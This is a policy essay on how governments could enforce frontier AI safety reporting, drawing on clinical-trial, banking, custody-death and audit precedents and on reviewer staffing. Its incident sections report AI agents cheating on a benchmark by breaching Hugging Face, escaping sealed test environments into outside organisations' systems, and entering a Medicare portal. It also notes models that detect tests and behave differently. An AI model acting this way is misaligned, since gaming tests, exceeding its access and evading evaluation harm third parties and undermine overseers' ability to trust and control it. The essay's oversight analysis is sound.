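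The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors of most drug and device trials, apart from the earliest stage of testing, to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register. Sponsors generally had one year after collecting the last data for the trial's main measurement. If a sponsor didn't correct a violation within 30 days of a notice, the FDA could seek up to $10,000 for each further day, an amount that has since risen with inflation. At the original rate, a sponsor that ignored the notice for a year could have owed about $3.35 million per trial.

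At first, few sponsors complied. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and found that only 13.4% had reported within a year. The government partly blamed unclear rules, and detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial whose results were due under the new regulations by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The FDA had still not fined anyone, even though the news site STAT had estimated in 2015 that the agency could have collected $25 billion from drug companies alone.

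In Becker's formula, F was large but p was close to zero, so the expected fine was also close to zero. The rise from 13% to 41% must have had other causes, though the two studies covered somewhat different sets of trials. The clearer rules probably helped, as did researchers who published lists of the sponsors that were late. Companies may also have complied more because they employ staff to file regulatory documents and need the FDA's approval for their next drug.

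The agency has since become a little more active. In April 2021 it sent Acceleron Pharma its first formal notice of noncompliance, over a kidney-cancer trial, and the company then submitted its results. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021) found in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* that the agency had sent only a few dozen preliminary warning letters, but that most recipients then filed. By the mid-2020s it had issued a handful of formal notices and apparently collected no fines.

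Sending a letter takes an agency almost no effort, so the FDA's reluctance is hard to excuse. Part of the reason is that it had to establish whether the law applied to each trial. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check, and would often know that a report was due because the model was on sale. It could send a warning in the first week. For an ordinary late filing, the regulator should then be able to impose a modest fine itself after a hearing, as the agencies in New York and Illinois can for registration failures. A regulator that has to ask prosecutors to sue a major company over one late document will usually let the matter drop.

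### Bank reports and the boy who cried wolf

Banks have the opposite problem, because they face large penalties for failing to file a report and hardly any for filing an unnecessary one. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when a transaction of $5,000 or more appears to involve crime, usually within 30 days of noticing it. In 2004 AmSouth Bank agreed to pay $50 million, partly for failing to file such reports. Banks responded to this and similar cases by filing reports as a precaution, which the industry calls defensive filing. The number of reports they filed rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to about 523,000 in 2005, although Congress also strengthened the law during that period, after the September 11 attacks.

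Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how more reports can give the government less information. In his model, a bank monitors transactions and privately judges how suspicious each one is. The government sees only which transactions the bank reports, and uses the reports to choose what to investigate. It fines the bank if it later discovers laundering in a transaction the bank did not report. Without a fine, the bank has no reason to monitor or report. If the fine is very high, the bank reports every transaction, and the government learns no more than it would from no reports.

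A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Let q be the chance that a transaction is criminal, c the cost of filing a report, p the chance that unreported laundering leads to a penalty, and F the fine. The bank files when q × p × F is greater than c, that is, when q is greater than c ÷ (p × F).

Suppose a report costs $200 and p is 10%. The bank handles a million transactions. Of these, 1,000 have a 30% chance of being criminal, 10,000 have a 2.5% chance, and the remaining 989,000 have a 0.05% chance. Investigators can examine 1,000 reports and cannot tell which are the most suspicious before examining them.

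| Fine for each missed case | Bank reports if the chance of crime exceeds | Reports filed | Criminal transactions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 300 |
| $100,000 | 2% | 11,000 | 50 |
| $10 million | 0.02% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports every criminal transaction, but investigators find almost none of them. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In this example, with the $100,000 fine, a fee of $1,800 would raise the cost of a report to $2,000, and the bank would again report only the 1,000 most suspicious transactions.

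The real system works better than the one in the bottom row, because suspicious activity reports include a written account and investigators can search them by name or account number years later. Still, FinCEN received about 4.7 million reports in the 2024 fiscal year, or nearly 13,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks in 2018. Among those that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The useful share is probably higher, since the group wants lighter rules and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce defensive filing by telling banks that they don't have to document every decision not to file.

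Frontier developers are too few to file millions of reports, but their incentives could be similar. Suppose an engineer finds that an AI agent has opened a file it should not have, and the company must decide whether this was a "loss of control", a term the FRONTIER Act leaves undefined. A confidential report might cost $20,000 in staff and legal time. If the expected fine for not reporting a critical incident is $27 million, filing costs less on average whenever the chance that the event counts as one is greater than about one in 1,350. Companies running thousands of agents could easily produce more such reports than a small office could read.

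The same $27 million was far too small to make the company disclose a result worth $500 million to hide. A uniform fine can therefore produce many trivial reports without getting companies to disclose serious results. Raising it for everyone would encourage disclosure of serious results but also produce more trivial reports. Penalties should depend on how dangerous the hidden information was, with the largest reserved for results that crossed a threshold the developer had fixed before the test. A company that reasonably judged a minor event not to be reportable, and recorded why at the time, should not be fined for it. Keeping such records would not burden a developer with a few hundred unusual events, as it does a bank with millions of transactions. A reporting fee would be harder to defend, since it would charge companies for warning the government about a danger.

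### Enforcement up to December 2026

California had apparently imposed no penalty under SB 53 by December 2026, during the law's first year in force. The Commission gained its power to fine model providers only in August and appears not to have used it. New York's penalties begin in January 2027. In Illinois, large developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028.

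The best-known allegation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. This kind of case is difficult to prosecute because the company wrote the rule it may have broken and can claim to know what the rule meant. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation.

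The first major lawsuit relied on older laws. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53.

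SB 53 would have suited the state's case poorly. The breach injured nobody, so it probably did not count as a reportable loss of control under California's narrow definition, and the state wanted more than a capped fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published about the breach. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

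The investigation also tested how well the state could obtain information that a developer had not volunteered. Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The complaint describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

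European officials would have a more direct remedy against a company that answered them in that way. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes among the grounds for a fine giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information and refusing it access to a model for evaluation. The Commission could fine the company up to 3% of its turnover for that answer alone, without proving that the model was dangerous or that the company had missed a report.

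## Finding missing and false reports

A reviewing body that sees only what developers file cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents is safe. The developer may have had no incident, or it may have had one and failed to notice it, decided that it didn't count, or hidden it.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a developer has a reportable incident in a given quarter, and that developers detect and report 60% of their incidents. If the quarter passes without a report, the chance that an incident happened anyway is (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. If developers report only 10% of their incidents, the chance is 18%, so the lack of a report barely changes the officials' estimate. These percentages are invented, and officials couldn't work out the real ones from the filings, which don't show what share of incidents goes unreported. They need information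 from outside audits, whistleblowers, independent records or tests that the government repeats itself.

### Late discoveries in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its platform before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The dates in the table below come from OpenAI's August technical report on the incident and from press coverage. Anthropic's Claude models also escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the faulty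 tests dated back to April.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |

Reporting deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident, so none would have applied in the month or more between the Medicare entry and its discovery. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the Australian government. If the entry counted as a "loss of control", the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed by 3 September, but the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department instead of the Australian government.

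OpenAI would have met the 72-hour deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach, since it disclosed the breach publicly a day after tracing the attack. Officials who relied on developers' reports would still have learned of it several days later than anyone who read Hugging Face's announcement. The agency should therefore review reports from victims as promptly as those from developers, and ask every frontier developer to search its logs when a victim can't identify the attacker. A law could also require developers to search their agents' logs at fixed intervals, so that they couldn't delay a report by not looking.

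### Audits in the FRONTIER Act and Illinois

An auditor can examine those logs without waiting for the developer to notice or admit a problem. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire a third party each year to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor may see whatever records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. Its report must describe and explain any material departures from the framework, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out.

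The bill doesn't explicitly require the auditor to look for unreported incidents. However, a company's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could test that process by sampling logged events. Suppose a company's logs contain 400 unusual events in a year, including 20 that it should have reported but didn't. An auditor who examines 60 events at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the company hid only two events, the chance falls to 28%. Random sampling would probably expose a careless company but could easily miss a single deliberate concealment. The auditor should also examine every event whose severity rating someone later lowered.

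The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the bill sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. For the top tier, the federal bill would add assessments every six months by a licensed verification organization, which would judge whether a company had followed its framework and whether its safeguards were adequate.

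Suppose the organization delivers an assessment to the Under Secretary and the company on 1 March. The company has until 15 March to tell the organization how it will fix any problems, and the organization has seven days to give its opinion of those plans. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary its own report, including that opinion. If the organization decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

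Even with simultaneous delivery, the company could bargain over the findings, because the bill doesn't stop the organization from showing it a draft first, as auditors often do to catch factual errors. The Under Secretary could deal with this by requiring a copy of every draft the company sees.

The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest assessors could disagree about that, so a generous assessment would be hard to prove false. An organization would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy that the company failed to adopt. It could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, much as banks file unnecessary reports. It would have little to fear from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because the bill makes it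 immune unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company chooses and pays its compliance auditor. The payment may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the company can replace a strict auditor the following year, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters through a trial of 473 industrial plants, run with the state regulator in Gujarat, India. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely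 that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. Because the main changes were made together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

The Commerce Department could adopt the same package by assigning a licensed organization to assess each developer, paying it from a levy on developers and repeating some of its tests. Developers would still bear the cost, but an assessor would no longer need to please a developer to keep the work.

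An auditor that does other business with its client has a further conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000, the year before the company collapsed, and $27 million from other work for it. In 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider that works inside the company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial dealings with the laboratories they assess.

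The FRONTIER Act's ban might not cover that relationship. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", and a developer could argue that the term means only owning shares. Verification organizations would face broader conflict-of-interest rules, but the Under Secretary hasn't written them yet.

### Too few auditors

Independent evaluation is done by a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that such groups need "a viable business model". Ziosi also thinks California must strengthen its evaluation system. Government and AI companies compete for the same people. One contributor to that report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

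The bill lets verification organizations subcontract work to specialists. It also requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report each year on the market, including how many verification organizations there are and how independent they are. These measures would help if the market grew, but the top tier has only about five companies, which may be too few to support several competing verification organizations. If there were only one or two, the Under Secretary would find it hard to revoke a licence, because the companies might then have nobody to assess them.

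With so few firms, it would make more sense for the government to employ the assessors itself. If each of the five companies needed a resident team of six, that would be 30 people. American bank regulators already keep examiners inside the largest banks. National banks pay for their supervision through fees, but they cannot choose their examiners. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

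Resident examiners don't guarantee good supervision. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. But its supervisors had found many of the bank's problems, and finding problems is the part of supervision that an outside auditor would do here. Private auditors would still be useful for companies in the large tier, where the work is narrower and there may be more clients.

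### Embedded evaluators

Some outside evaluators already work inside the laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

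Anthropic announced the terms for METR's embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

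Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Reuters, SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An unfavourable review could therefore stay private, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

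OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because each evaluator gets the access its assessment needs instead of general employee-level access. That criticism is fair, and the difference matters for finding missing reports because an evaluator with general access can investigate something odd that it was not looking for.

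Apollo's project could still uncover unreported incidents. Its team of six will spend four months checking several claims, including the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

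These arrangements give outsiders more information than any American law does, but they are voluntary, and the companies choose who takes part. If an embedded team discovered an unreported incident, it would have no legal duty to tell the authorities. Congress could create that duty and protect the team from any contract that forbade the disclosure.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

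California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report and take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

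Outside evaluators are not on that list. An employee who told METR about a hidden test result would have no clear protection under SB 53, however serious the result was. The law's special protection also doesn't cover contractors, or an ordinary engineer who noticed that someone had copied a model's weights. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. But SB 53 may not require a company to report a theft that has hurt nobody, so the company's failure to report it may not be a violation.

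Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform officers and directors of reports at least every quarter. This may be enough for a problem that senior managers would want to fix, but it is less useful if they already know about the problem and have decided to hide it.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Its June predecessor, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as its transparency rules. A separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been with a House committee since May 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the committee had not marked it up. The European Union's general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act and protects contractors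 and job applicants as well as employees.

A reward might persuade more people to come forward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. At the same rates, California's maximum fine for one violation would yield a reward of at most $300,000, less than many frontier researchers earn in a year. Legal protection and a secure way to contact officials would probably matter more.

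### The Death in Custody Reporting Act

Officials can also check the reports they receive against records that others keep. The American law on deaths in custody shows that this works well, but also that the responsible agency may not do it.

In the 1990s the reporter Mike Masterson wrote a series of articles about deaths in jails and prisons, and found that nobody was counting them. He took the articles to lawmakers in Washington. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, credits this with helping bring about the Death in Custody Reporting Act of 2000. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, made a promising start at collecting reports from prisons and jails. Deaths during arrest were harder to count because the information had to come from nearly 18,000 police agencies.

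The first act expired in 2006. In 2014, Congress passed a new version that requires states receiving certain federal policing grants to report deaths in custody to the Justice Department. If a state doesn't comply, the Attorney General may cut its grant by up to 10%. The department later moved the data collection from its statisticians to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, which hands out the grants.

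The GAO examined states' reports of deaths in custody for the 2021 fiscal year. Above the Law's *1,000 Deaths In Custody Went Unreported Last Year* quotes the GAO's finding that 47 states submitted data, but only two supplied every required detail in every record. Seventy percent of all the records lacked at least one required item, such as the person's age or the circumstances of the death.

The GAO looked for missing reports by comparing the states' submissions with public sources. GAO's *Deaths in Custody* identified nearly 1,000 deaths that states had potentially failed to report. Law & Crime, citing a Senate investigation, reports that at least 341 of these were prison deaths that states had disclosed on their own websites, and at least 649 were arrest deaths listed in a nonprofit's public database. The real total may have been higher, because some states did not publish data on prison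 deaths.

The Justice Department could have made the same comparison, but officials told the GAO in September 2022 that they had not studied the state data, partly because it was incomplete. As of August 2022, nearly eight years after the new act passed, the department had not determined whether any state complied, so it had no finding to justify cutting a state's grant. It doesn't appear to have cut any since. In December 2023 it issued guidelines for judging compliance. The Marshall Project reported in August 2025 that experts still could not tell whether the department's numbers were accurate.

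Frontier AI regulators could look for missing and false reports by checking companies' reports against other records every quarter, and could publish the number of discrepancies. They could start with a list of frontier models on sale and check that each has a transparency report. To find unreported incidents, they could search victims' announcements, court filings and reports from security companies.

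### Estimating what both lists miss

Capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals, can also help estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists, based on how much the lists overlap. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year, an independent database lists 10, and 6 appear on both. The developers reported 6 of the 10 incidents in the database, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total is about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about 4 are missing from both.

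This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. A developer has more reason to report an incident that journalists already know about, so the real number missing would probably be higher than the estimate. With so few incidents, the estimate would also be very rough.

A 2015 assessment for the Bureau of Justice Statistics applied this method to killings by police. It estimated that the bureau's programme had recorded at most 49% of them, and that about 28% appeared in neither the programme's records nor the FBI's. An AI agency that published a similar estimate would at least give the public some idea of how far to trust a year with few reports.

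### Repeat testing by government

Record matching works for incidents because they usually leave traces outside the company. A test result often leaves none, so the best way to check it is to rerun the test.

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 62 of 100 biology questions correctly, and government testers get a score of 55 on 100 similar questions. That gap doesn't show that the developer lied, because with so few questions the scores would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions in each test, a gap of a little over 4 points would be enough.

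Government testers also need to know that they have the same model the developer tested. The developer could file a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, on the day it ran its own test. Government testers could then recompute the hash on the developer's computers. If the two hashes matched, the developer could not have substituted a safer version.

Even then, a second test may repeat the weaknesses of the first. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. A different result when an agent is retested is therefore weaker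 evidence of a false report than a different score on a fixed set of questions.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why testers should vary the conditions. The cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In 2014 researchers led by West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have produced the same false result. Some AI models can also detect tests, even though nobody programmed them to, so government testers should include tasks that look like ordinary use.

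The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but only for the largest developers and only through a verification organization. The government's own testers would still depend on voluntary agreements for access to the model. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it directly or appoint independent experts to do so.

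## Staffing and funding the reviewing body

Officials can check reports and repeat tests only if they have staff who understand the results. Among the American bodies that receive frontier AI reports, or might under a new law, only CAISI already has a team of experienced model testers. CAISI is small, and no law requires developers to send it anything.

### The reviewing bodies compared

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Relevant experience |
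|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No separate AI figure | Over 1,000 in the whole agency | Disaster response |
| New York's frontier AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure | Supervising banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | No separate AI figure | No separate AI figure | Disaster response and nuclear safety |
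| European AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | AI law and policy, with some model evaluation |
| CAISI | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Probably under 45 | Testing frontier models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million | More than three times CAISI's | Testing frontier models |

The three states appear not to have published how many people will work on frontier AI. New York's office has the most relevant parent agency, because the Department of Financial Services has received cyber incident reports from banks and insurers within 72 hours since 2017. The European AI Office also promotes AI and supports research, so only some of its staff work on model safety. In 2025 it offered about €9 million in contracts for outside firms to help it evaluate models.

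The CAISI headcount is an estimate. IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, puts the full cost of a technical employee there at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if CAISI bought no computing power. The British budget is also inferred. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI's $10 million allocation is about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The two ratios agree if the second counts CAISI's loan from a government technology fund as part of CAISI's funding.

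California's office has a poor record of completing its own reports. State law requires it to complete a review within 180 days of each declared disaster. It has completed only six of the more than 100 reviews due since 2017, according to Margolis in *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*. After a critical state audit in 2019, the office's director blamed a staff shortage and said the people who wrote the reviews were also working on the disasters. The office has since hired more people, but the state's legislative analysts could not say whether this had helped.

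Reading a developer's incident report takes much less work than reviewing a wildfire. But if the same people did both, a report of stolen model weights that arrived during a fire could wait for weeks. California should therefore give the AI work to staff who have no emergency duties.

### CAISI's unsettled leadership

CAISI has better technical staff than its budget suggests. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI. But it has struggled to keep a director in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days into the job, when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, stepped down in July, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, then took over as acting head.

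In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. It later renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

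A closer link with the White House could bring CAISI more money and attention. Transformer reports that the center had little influence over the government's decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though it seems to have tested the technology. But the White House wants American companies to dominate the AI market, so it has a reason to play down a bad result. Outsiders could not tell whether it had done so unless the assessments were published.

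The FRONTIER Act would do little to protect its reviewer from this kind of pressure. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no fixed term. A five-year term, with removal only for misconduct or neglect, would make it harder to dismiss an official over an unwelcome finding. Courts have recently been hostile to such limits on the president's power, so Congress should also require the Under Secretary to publish a summary of each review.

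### How many reviewers the filings need

Suppose six developers each file 16 documents a year: four transparency reports, four quarterly summaries of internal risk, two outside assessments, the company's two responses to them, an audit, a framework update, a justification for changing the framework, and a registration form. That makes 96 filings. If each takes 120 hours to review and a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, the body needs about eight specialists (96 × 120 ÷ 1,500 = 7.7).

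The 120 hours per filing allow three weeks to read a document, check its figures, question the developer and have a colleague review the conclusions. Reviewing a registration form would take far less time, and reviewing a biology trial might take more. The body would need about three people if filings averaged 40 hours each, and about 19 if they averaged 300.

Eight people might still be too few, because they would not be interchangeable. The filings cover biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons, hacking and loss of control. Two specialists in each field would make ten people, and one resignation would leave a field with a single reviewer. Rival developers also tend to release models at about the same time, so three biology chapters could arrive in the same fortnight.

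Reviewing incident reports could take more staff than reviewing the scheduled filings. Suppose each of the six developers reported 80 events a year, the lowest number of control losses that California alleges at OpenAI. At 40 hours a report, the reviews would take 19,200 hours, or about 13 more people. Most of the events would probably be minor, but reviewers would have to read the reports to know which ones were.

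At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, these 21 reviewers would cost about $7.4 million a year. Repeat tests would cost extra. IFP estimates that a well-equipped CAISI would spend $13.7 million a year on monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, excluding most computing costs. Together, these come to about $21 million, twice CAISI's current appropriation. This total includes some spending on monitoring foreign models, but it also leaves out managers, lawyers and secure offices.

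The U.S. House of Representatives text would involve much less reading than this, because it requires review of incident reports and internal-risk summaries but not of transparency reports, audits or outside assessments. Of the 96 scheduled filings, the reviewing body would have to read only the 24 quarterly summaries, which would take about two people.

### Money in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act contains no appropriation and no special hiring power. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, write licensing rules for verification organizations, define which changes to a model or framework are significant, and open two secure reporting channels. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registration, which might fund one clerical position if about six companies register.

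Congress often creates a duty in one law and funds it in another, so the bill's lack of funding is not necessarily an oversight. But the Under Secretary would have to start by borrowing staff from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The bill does not mention CAISI or transfer its testers to the new office.

At a hearing the day before he introduced the bill, its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, estimated that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His separate bill to make CAISI permanent, H.R. 9363, provides $20 million a year. He had proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

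The Great American AI Act, the June House discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act partly replaced, was much more generous. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, although Congress would still have had to pass a separate spending law to provide the money. The draft would also have let CAISI charge large developers and verification organizations for the cost of its work and spend the fees without another vote in Congress. The July bill should have kept this power. The draft's one serious weakness was that CAISI's legal basis would have expired after three years, about when its first recruits were becoming experienced.

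CAISI currently depends on the annual budget. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut spending on NIST's laboratories as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. The plan did not propose compulsory reporting, so this estimate excludes the cost of reviewing compulsory reports.

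### Pay, hiring and clearances

IFP's cost estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale. A frontier laboratory may pay an experienced researcher several times that. If the market rate is $1 million, matching it for eight reviewers would add about $6.4 million a year, which is trivial beside what the companies spend on AI. But governments rarely pay a technical specialist more than a cabinet secretary. Even the June draft, which would have freed CAISI from most civil-service pay rules, capped salaries at the vice president's, which is under $300,000.

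Some good people will work for less than laboratories pay. The UK institute has recruited from leading laboratories with advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. It can offer early access to unreleased models and influence within government, where its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. A recruit who expects officials to ignore or suppress the results has less reason to take the pay cut. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested to Congress that experts could serve "tours of duty". A two-year tour would suit model testing, where skills go out of date quickly, but permanent staff should lead the reviews because reviewers also need to remember what a developer promised three years earlier.

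Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months after that. An expert who applied in March might not see a classified evaluation until the following January, by which time the developer could have replaced the model. An agency can shorten the wait by hiring without the usual competition and by giving the recruit unclassified filings to review during the security check. NIST already has a faster route for critical technical experts, but the law limits it to 15 people. The June draft would have removed the limit.

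Borrowing staff is quicker still. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, state government or qualifying nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, extendable to four. CAISI could borrow a virologist from Stanford but not an engineer from OpenAI, because the act does not cover ordinary companies. Other agencies can also lend people without charge. IFP regards these loans as stopgaps that could not staff even a minimal version of the center. The loans can also end abruptly, since the virologist's department may want her back mid-review.

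### Moving between laboratories and government

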